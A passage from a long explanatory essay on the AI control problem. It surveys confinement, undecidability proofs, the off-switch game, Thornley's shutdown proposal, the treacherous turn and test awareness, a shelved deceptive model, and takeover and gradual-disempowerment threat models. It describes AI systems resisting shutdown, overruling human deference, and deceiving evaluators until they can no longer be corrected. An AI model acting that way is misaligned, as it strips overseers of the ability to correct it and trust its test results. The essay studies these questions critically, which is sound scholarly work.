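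In the 2012 symposium, Yampolskiy argued that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign. The pressure to build unconfined systems also works against his own proposal. Companies now connect language agents to email, software and the internet because agents that can act are worth more, and few developers have chosen to keep their systems confined while competitors go ahead.

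### Checking a program for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that even if confinement worked perfectly and experts could examine the machine for as long as they liked, no procedure could guarantee the right verdict. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to predict whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Roughly, if a perfect predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

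The argument about harm goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
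4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not support such a broad conclusion. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the proof concerns a procedure that works for *every* program, whereas engineers need to know about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable.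 Yampolskiy, who thinks confinement is unlikely to succeed, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

The assumption about running any program doesn't close the gap. As CSER observes, a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do. Designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either.

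One of the examples that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show the difficulty now supports the other side, because it shows that particular cases can be settled even when the general problem is unsolvable. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can and then stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In a 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the group reported that about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved, and that nobody knew whether any of them beat the record holder. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

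A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes declining to answer. It could approve a program only when it has found a proof of safety and reject everything else, including many harmless programs. It would then never approve a harmful one. The halting problem rules out a checker that is always right *and* always gives a verdict. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. If so, the result is hardly alarming, since people accept a small chance of failure in bridges and aircraft.

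*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe, combining them in ways that preserve safety, and making sure that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network that runs once and stops could in principle be checked by trying every input, but an input of just 300 bits, about 38 typed characters, has some 10⁹⁰ possible values, too many to try. It is more practical to have a second program, the judge, check each output as it appears and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default.

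This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, so safety depends on how good the judge is. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, somebody still has to define what people want, which is the older problem of stating human values exactly. A judge that checks outputs one at a time could also miss a harmful plan made of harmless steps. Melo and colleagues point out that running a language model in a loop, so that it acts as an agent, can break the guarantee unless designers limit the number of steps.

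Safety is harder to verify when a system can modify itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people might verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general procedure can tell whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, on this view, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that somebody must verify. Like the earlier proof, this one covers all systems and all possible modifications, so it doesn't rule out verifying particular ones. Developers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, or examine each new version afresh. Either would slow improvement, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Chalmers thought it optimistic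 to expect the first AI+ to come from a project that requires safety proofs, because they constrain development so heavily.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny must be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent system without its restrictions would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

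So computability theory adds little to the case for the control problem. The practical difficulties are much more serious. Nobody has a precise definition of harm, and nobody can yet prove anything so general about a large language model acting in the real world. CSER says that a system may be predictable in principle and still have dangerous consequences that nobody foresees. Conversely, the 2016 paper notes that people run billions of programs without proof that, for example, a telephone app won't start a nuclear war, and are right to be confident. But that confidence comes from long experience with programs that don't pursue goals, and it may not carry over to one that does.

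### The off switch

People can use an off switch without a theory of harm, since they only have to notice that things are going badly and press it. Turing mentioned the idea in 1951, when he spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But most goals give a machine reason to avoid shutdown, as the theorem of Turner and colleagues illustrates.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that would want to keep its switch working. A robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. The human can't write down her preferences in full, but she can judge this plan. The robot's incentive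 to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the human never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 9. The robot gains 2 by keeping its off switch because her decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off one time in ten, as often as this human would, waiting would be worth only 6.3, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

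Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, she allows a good plan 70% of the time, which adds 6.3 to the expected value of waiting, and a bad plan 30% of the time, which subtracts 0.6. Waiting is then worth 5.7, and the robot does better to act without asking. The break-even error rate is 2 in 11, about 18%. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, the break-even rate falls to about 2%. A better informed machine therefore has less reason to defer, and the machines in the control problem are assumed to be much better informed than people.

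*The Off-Switch Game* assumes a milder form of human error, in which people seldom get important decisions wrong, and finds a similar pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is very sure what the human wants and knows she is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences to a robot, which estimates them. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

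A machine can be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off on the way. If the machine's beliefs are accurate, overruling an unreliable human is better for that human. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is confident and mistaken. Its calculation then gives the wrong answer because it relies on the mistaken beliefs.

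Designers need the robot's uncertainty to be about right. A robot made as uncertain as possible would defer readily but be of little use, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers also can't easily check whether a machine that knows more than they do is uncertain enough.

The game is also limited to a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. The game's inventors point out that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. More importantly, the robot starts out wanting what is best for the human. A robot that wants only paperclips gains nothing from learning that she dislikes the plan. The proposal is therefore a form of motivation selection, and it works only if developers have already given the machine roughly the right goal.

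Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might refuse to defer to people even when it is uncertain about their preferences. One reason is that it might not value learning. The proof in the off-switch game resembles Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never expects free information to make it worse off. That theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably turn down free evidence. A trained system, like a human being, is not guaranteed to satisfy Good's assumptions.

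Neth's other reason is that even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. This could happen because the human makes mistakes, as with the human who errs 30% of the time, or because the robot's initial beliefs rule out the truth. For example, if the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, it assigns a value of 10 both to acting and to waiting for a faultless human, so the slightest loss from delay is enough to make it act. Neth's two reasons show that uncertainty about human preferences isn't sufficient to ensure that machines defer, although the off-switch game had made it seem nearly sufficient. They don't show that machines will refuse to defer.

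### Agents that do not mind when they stop

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets a more modest goal than a machine that wants to be corrected. He looks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so. The problem is worse with patient agents, which will give up more to control whether the button is pressed because they care more about the distant future.

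A simple case shows why the problem is hard. Suppose that a machine can either stop today, having made 10 paperclips, or run for a year and make 1,000. If it prefers to run, it has a reason to protect itself from the off button, and if it prefers to stop, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button. Indifference seems to be the only other possibility, and one extra paperclip would end it. Suppose that the machine could make 11 paperclips before stopping today. It prefers 11 to 10, and it rated stopping with 10 as highly as running for a year, so it must now prefer to stop.

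Thornley's proposed solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in law may have no preference, and may still have none if the law salary rises slightly. Someone who was indifferent between the two would then prefer law. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The agent would prefer 11 paperclips to 10 if it stopped today in both cases, but it would have no preference between stopping today and running for a year.

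The agent also needs a rule for risky choices. Under Thornley's rule, it rejects an option if another does at least as well for every possible running time and better for some. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will switch a machine off after one day, and otherwise they will let it run for two. If it simply works, it makes 10 paperclips in one day or 20 in two, an average of 15. If it puts some effort into resisting shutdown, it makes only 9 or 19, but the chance of an early shutdown falls to 1%, so the average rises to 18.9. An ordinary maximiser would resist because the average is higher. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 and 20 with 19, and doesn't resist because resisting is worse in both cases.

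One objection is that gaps in an agent's preferences make it exploitable. The machine might trade stopping today with 11 paperclips for running a year, since it has no preference between them, and then trade that for stopping today with 10, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse than that. Bales's doubts about the dangers of exploitation also weaken the objection. John Wentworth and David Lorell object in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better by committing to choices that fill the gaps, so the gaps might not last.

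A perhaps more practical difficulty is that the rule stops the agent from giving up output to avoid shutdown, but not from avoiding shutdown by accident. If a change to the factory raised output from 10 to 11 and from 20 to 22, but happened to make the button less reliable, the agent would prefer the change. Designers would have to rule out such side effects separately. The proposal also doesn't prevent harm that an agent does before anybody thinks of pressing the button.

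Developers would also have to train machines to have these preferences. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid-like worlds to choose more or less at random between shorter and longer runs, as the proposal requires. This shows that such agents are possible, but they are much simpler than a capable system that plans for months. The proposal still has an important advantage over the off-switch game because it doesn't require the machine to have the right goal, and even an agent whose only goal was to make paperclips could have these preferences.

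### Good behaviour as evidence

All these remedies require people to find out what a machine is like, and testing is the obvious way to do that. Vold and Harris give opacity and unpredictability as reasons why people might lose control. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made some moves that its engineers and expert players had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because everybody knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win. People testing a machine with unknown goals would understand neither its actions nor their purpose.

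Bostrom worries that a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until people could no longer correct it. Before then, it would pass the same tests as a well-meaning machine. He calls the later change in its behavior the treacherous turn.

The legal philosopher John Danaher thinks accepting this worry has troubling consequences. In *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* (2015), he compares it with a reply to the argument that a good God would not allow so much pointless suffering. Sceptical theists say God's knowledge is so far beyond ours that our failure to see a reason for some suffering is no evidence that there isn't one. Critics answer that this scepticism extends to other questions. If God may have unknown reasons for anything, people can't tell whether to prevent a given evil, or even whether God is deceiving them for some good purpose.

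Danaher sees the same move in Bostrom's argument. If a superintelligence might have hidden reasons for behaving well, no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence that it is safe. Danaher thinks this could be a reason to reject the argument, because it makes a belief in danger immune to evidence, or a further reason to stop developing AI, because nobody could ever show that it was safe to continue.

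How strongly good behaviour counts as evidence that a machine is safe depends on how well a hostile machine could hide. Suppose that people initially think there is a 20% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a hostile one would reveal itself in 1% of tests. After 100 clean tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 8%. If it would reveal itself in only one test in 10,000, the chance falls only to 19.8%. So Danaher's conclusion holds only for a nearly perfect deceiver. Weaker systems make mistakes, so their good behaviour is some evidence that they are safe, but that evidence weakens as systems get better at recognising tests. Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that this ability already matters in practice.

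The comparison with God also fails because developers can look inside a machine, which nobody can do with God. They have complete access to the numbers that make up a neural network, and can run the same network many times or alter parts of it. If they could read a machine's goals or plans from its internal activity, its good behaviour would no longer be their only evidence. Bostrom's argument would then be less like sceptical theism and more like an ordinary warning about relying on behavioural tests.

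By late 2026 this reply had limited support. Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, were moving away from trying to explain the networks completely, which had proved difficult. They would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. They were having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already based some of its monitors on such tools. But the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Evidence from inside a model is therefore of some use, but nobody can yet use it to certify the model's goals.

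For now, behavioural tests can still reveal problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's test results. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

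A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. A model that fails has something wrong with it, or at least with how it responds to the test, but a model that passes may still have faults that the test missed. If developers revise a model until it passes, they may remove the fault or only the signs of it, and the more often they reuse the same tests for this, the weaker the evidence from a pass becomes. They also need evidence from checks that the model has not been trained to pass, which is one reason to want better tools for examining the model's internal workings.

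### Checkpoints

Many critics think people would have plenty of chances to intervene before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. According to this argument, people would first have to build the superintelligence, give up control of the resources it depends on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Since they could intervene at each of these points, they can prevent the catastrophe.

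The argument has distinguished supporters. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to produce oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, although he was mostly worried about people misusing it.

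Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They find the later ones unconvincing because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion. It would probably find ways to get resources without people's consent, make itself hard to do without, and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This argument seems right about a superintelligence that is already hostile and well established. But its conclusion partly follows from the definition, and it barely addresses the intermediate period when systems might be better than people at many things and still depend on them for electricity and repairs. Slower AI progress would lengthen that period and make the later checkpoints more useful.

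They think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, researchers can easily misread a model's internal workings, and competition encourages developers to play down risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined it.

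OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial counterexample, since a developer recognised a problem and made a sacrifice. But the company had already built the model, so the decision was a check on its release rather than its development. OpenAI also acted alone and had a successor ready within a couple of months, and it would be far harder to stop an entire industry for years.

Having several checkpoints gives less protection than it seems to, because people who miss the danger at one are more likely to miss it at the others. People who wrongly believe that a system is safe will go on building it, supply it with chips, let it run factories and see no reason to switch it off. One convincing but mistaken test result could therefore lead them to miss the danger at every checkpoint. If they had an even chance of missing it at each of five checkpoints, and these chances were independent,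 they would miss it at all five only about 3% of the time. Because the chances are linked, the figure would be higher.

The argument's conclusion is also compatible with serious risk. People can prevent most road accidents by making the right decisions at various points, but accidents still happen. Pinker's advice would certainly work if everyone followed it. Whether they will depends partly on whether anyone can show in time which machines they shouldn't build.

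## How this differs from controlling people, firms and other technologies

People have always had to rely on others they couldn't fully control. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. The principal relies on an agent to do something, but the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's 2014 book for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, gives the example of someone who is too busy to look for a house and hires an agent to find one. The agent won't have to live in the house, and the client can't tell how many houses the agent has seen or how hard the agent bargained.

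Bostrom sees two problems of this sort in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsors, perhaps a government, and the engineers they hire. Company owners have much the same trouble with managers, and deal with it by paying managers partly in shares and checking what they do. The second is between the engineers and the system they build, which Bostrom calls the control problem and thinks is unique.

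Any two control problems differ in some way, so his claim needs a test. A reasonable one is whether more of the familiar remedies, such as closer audits or heavier penalties, would be enough. If so, the difference is one of degree. If the remedies would stop working however much people used them, it is one of kind.

### Experts, markets, children and bombs

People often hire agents who know far more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and they can testify against a bad one. Licensing boards, second opinions and malpractice suits all depend on experts being able to judge their peers. No human expert could judge a superintelligence in this way. Another AI system might, but only if people could trust it.

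Economists have rarely studied such cases. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a review of the research, found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave the example of a machine rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide. Its owner expects it to capture carbon, and has never thought of a chemical reaction that would remove the carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone. A model of this case immediately predicts disaster, and Garrett suggests that economists have paid it little attention because the result is so obvious. The modest losses in standard models are therefore not evidence that losses would be modest in such cases. A model that predicts disaster also isn't evidence that disaster is likely, because the prediction follows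 directly from the model's assumptions.

Even if large companies are superhuman agents that governments already control, they differ from AI systems because they rely on employees to make and carry out their plans. A company can outwit a regulator, but its employees can resign, leak documents or go to work for the regulator. An AI system has no employees who might have second thoughts, and the tools for reading its internal activity are still unreliable.

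Speed is a more familiar problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall. No human supervisor could have reacted in time. People control fast systems by deciding in advance when those systems must stop. This works well against foreseen faults but less well against a system that looks for gaps in the safeguards, though that difficulty comes from the system's goals and abilities more than its speed.

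Copying is familiar too, from computer viruses and diseases. It can help the agent, because a million copies of a capable system could do a great deal together. They would all share any fault in its goals. But the review of the economics points out that copying can also help the principal, who could make several otherwise identical agents bid for a task and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. AI is much easier to copy than a skilled worker, so this competition might be fierce. It would fail if the copies cooperated because they had the same goals.

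Parents, like AI developers, shape a mind without being able to specify its goals, and their children often become more capable than they are. But children are born with human emotions, grow up slowly, and enter a society full of adults who can restrain them. Developers have none of these advantages, though they can test a system thousands of times and retrain it if they dislike the result, so it isn't obvious whose job is harder.

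Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, points out that engineers usually make technology safe by trial and error, and that this method fails if the first serious error leaves people unable to correct anything. He admits that people might learn enough from weaker systems, but doubts that they will. Physicists faced a similar risk before the first atomic test in 1945, when they calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could settle the question on paper because the atmosphere would behave the same way whatever they concluded, but a machine that knows people are testing it may behave differently.

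Dung also thinks AI would be harder to ban than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes a large project that inspectors can look for, the weapon adds little to economic growth, and nobody disputes that it is dangerous. Even so, the number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen. These differences are large, but they are differences of degree.

### Hanson's generations

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers had described nothing new. The human population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years among foragers and every thousand among farmers, while the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every few months or less. Hanson therefore expects vast gains in mental capacity within centuries, whether or not machines that design machines are special.

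Hanson also thinks the resulting conflicts are familiar. Older people have always had to live beside younger ones who were becoming stronger than they were and who rejected some of their values. The young could in principle take everything the old own, but in rich countries they mostly don't, because people save during their working lives and the law protects their savings. Hanson proposes to handle superintelligence the same way, through strictly enforced retirement and bequest contracts. Machines would have to respect people's property, and people could pay later generations to keep certain loyalties. Interest would fund these payments, since $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $17 million in two centuries. He concedes that the law now enforces few such bequests, because people dislike being governed by the dead.

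Chalmers replied that the comparison fails because the gap in power would be enormous. People might have less to offer the machines than the machines could gain by ignoring them, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He mentioned what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Contracts might work if the machines' values were enough like ours, but then people would already have solved much of the control problem.

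That doesn't quite answer Hanson's best point. He expects machines to keep their promises to people because they will need contracts with one another and will fear that cheating people would undermine the whole practice, not out of respect for their elders. His blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* recommends that people and machines use the same institutions to keep the peace within each group as between the two. The more closely peace within the groups is tied to peace between them, the harder it would be to abolish human property without damaging everyone else's.

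Yet societies have often enforced contracts among insiders while denying outsiders the same protection. Slaveholders enforced debts against one another, and colonists broke treaties with indigenous nations while honouring their own mortgages. Hanson's arrangement would need machines that either could not exclude humans in this way or would lose too much by doing so. It would also need many machines of roughly equal power, since one that dominated all the others would not need courts.

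### Bargaining instead of control

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig made a related proposal in his 2019 paper, *The problem of superintelligence*, arguing that the problem is political, not technological. In his view, people should expect to live alongside another intelligent agent, with each side able to hurt the other, and should ask how the two can do so peacefully. He warned that trying to control the agent might provoke the very catastrophe that control is meant to prevent. His advice is sensible if both sides are vulnerable, but people have little to bargain with if only they are.

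In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turn the idea into a problem in game theory. They suppose that people and capable, misaligned AI systems each have reason to strike first, because each expects the other to. The illustrative numbers below show what one side gets from each choice, and the game is the same for the other side.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
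|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | 7 | 2 |

Suppose humans and AI systems each get 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 instead of 5. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could trade. If future trade is worth 3 to each side and any war would end it, peace is worth 8, more than the 7 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, because 2 is better than 0, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

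Chalmers's objection to Hanson also applies here. If a system became powerful enough to win with almost no losses and take the land and energy that people use, a surprise attack might be worth 12 to it, and trade worth 3 would no longer be enough to deter it. Human work would probably also be worth less to it by then. Trade can be worthwhile even when one side is better at everything, but the stronger side might still gain more by force.

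The proposal looks better for systems that are strong but far from invincible. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that nations often trade when they could fight, partly because even the winner of a war may lose a great deal. People under attack could try to switch the system off, use AI systems they still controlled, or ally with rival ones. An AI system that took these risks seriously might prefer to pay people for their work.

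Giving AI systems rights could create new dangers. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) considers four futures, which vary by whether AI systems are conscious and whether the public believes they are. It rates the risk of human disempowerment as high in both futures where the public believes it, and medium in the other two. If AI systems have rights, cooperation with them can break down, and they can exploit people's trust. These ratings are matters of judgement, and they don't refute Salib and Goldstein, who are mainly concerned with what happens if AI systems have nothing to lose by fighting. But contracts could give an AI system a lawful way to gradually acquire the power people feared it would seize.

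### Is human weakness the real problem?

Swoboda and colleagues examine another argument for treating AI like other technologies, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its supporters say that AI endangers humanity only when ordinary human failings are also involved, such as careless design, gullible use or partisan regulation. They conclude that, because people have good reason to reduce these failings anyway, there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

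Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human conduct would remove many serious risks, but they reject the conclusion. Several groups of researchers might each work carefully and still create a danger that appears only when somebody combines their results. A supporter could reply that failing to foresee the combination was also a human failing, but then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the advice to reduce it is too general to act on. A power company that knows its operators make mistakes must still find out what a reactor does when the cooling fails. Similarly, people can't tell which failings matter most with superintelligence unless they study how it might go wrong.

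Human frailty may also be harder to overcome than the argument assumes. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that some of the best experts must be badly wrong.

### Does the problem need an intelligence explosion?

A sudden explosion would make most of these comparisons irrelevant, because institutions would have no time to adapt. Several recent arguments do without one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses six premises, with a probability for each:

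1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
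6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all the premises are true, about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He describes the figures as subjective probabilities for imprecise claims. They are more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them, since two people who both arrive at 5% might disagree about every premise.

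The systems Carlsmith describes need only be very good at things that bring power, such as science, business, hacking and persuasion. Dung similarly thinks that AI could disempower humanity without being superintelligent, because it would work tirelessly and in large numbers. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone able to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies.

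Dung's argument has five steps: by 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity; they will build it; some of it will be misaligned; some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity; and it will succeed. The last step is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. This makes the first step harder to defend, since Dung must show that people could build something so powerful. Dung supports it by comparison with humans, who came to dominate other mammals through superior mental abilities. The comparison is suggestive, but people design AI and can test copies of it, which other mammals could not do with humans.

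Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion, since he thinks one is improbable, but he sees three extra difficulties for them. First, slower progress makes it harder for AI to gain global dominance, because rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. A defender might answer that no single system needs to dominate, because AI systems could gain control together if they cooperated better with one another than with people. This is possible, but a defender has to argue for it, and people could try to divide the systems.

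The defender must also show that less extreme abilities are enough for a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, so showing that AI could hack banks or misfire missiles is not enough. This is a strong objection to stories in which AI kills everybody by fairly ordinary means. It is a weaker objection to stories in which humans permanently lose power, since conquerors have often ruled populations they could not have exterminated. But those conquerors usually had help from some of the people they ruled, and a defender should say where AI would get that help and why it would last.

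Finally, the defender must show why people should act now. Future generations may know more and be richer, and current safety methods may not suit later systems, just as methods designed for older, rule-based programs might be little use for neural networks. By late 2026 the case for acting now seemed easier to make. AI was already close to the level of an average human by Chalmers's standard, and at Anthropic it had noticeably sped up the research. Developers can now test safety methods on systems that may be closely related to those that worry Carlsmith and Dung, although a new kind of AI could still make the results obsolete.

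### Losing control without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. On this account, someone could reject everything philosophers have written about superintelligence and still think AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

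People might also lose influence gradually, without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen even if no AI system set out to gain power, because machines would become more competitive than people as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, observes that "gradual" may be a misleading word, since the process might take only a few years.

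Hanson objected to a similar scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano because he took it to imply that AI agents would extract enormous "agency rents", the extra rewards that agents can get when their principals can't monitor them perfectly. He thought economic research counted against this. Christiano answered that his scenario needed only ordinary rents. AI could make people richer and still leave them with a smaller share of power. If total wealth grew tenfold and the human share fell from all of it to a fifth, people would be twice as rich but could no longer outbid the machines for the things the machines most wanted. The review of the economics points out that the standard models measure the size of the rents but don't cover what agents do with them afterwards.

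Bales asks more carefully what people would lose, separating power *to* do things from power *over* others. One party can gain power to do things without anybody else losing it, as with Tarsney's friends ordering a pizza, so AI could become more powerful without people losing as much power as it gains. Even power over people need not harm them. A good basketball coach, for example, directs the players with their consent and for their benefit.

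He distinguishes three ways people might lose power. In *domination*, AI has illegitimate power over them. In *incapacitation*, they lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is going. These don't have to happen together. People might live comfortably under AI systems that made all the important decisions, or struggle to find food while still holding elections that mattered.

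How dangerous an AI system is depends partly on how far its goals extend. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has no reason to take over civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might. Bales also questions the idea that AI would dominate people to use their labour or prevent their interference. A weak system couldn't do it, and an extremely strong one might have no need to, because people could neither help it much nor threaten it. This reason for domination would then apply only within a middle range of ability, which might not exist. A very strong system could still harm people incidentally, by using resources they needed.

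Being replaced in a job, or even in many jobs, is not an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Carlsmith is concerned with power that AI takes from people against their will, and he doesn't assume that people should always keep power.

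A gradual loss of influence to AI differs only in degree from problems societies already have, until people can no longer reverse it. Markets and bureaucracies also produce results that nobody chose, and people respond with elections, strikes and competition law. AI could weaken these remedies badly, since a strike achieves little when employers don't need the workers. The remedies would still help somewhat if people used them early enough.

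A hostile superintelligence would pose a different kind of problem because the usual methods of control could fail entirely. Audits, lawsuits, sanctions and competition all depend on somebody being able to tell what an agent is doing or penalize it for doing wrong. Speed, copying and goals that nobody chose make both harder. But if no person, institution or trustworthy machine could do either, more auditors and stricter laws would not help, and people would be safe only if the machine's own goals happened to protect them.

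## Is the problem worth philosophers' attention?

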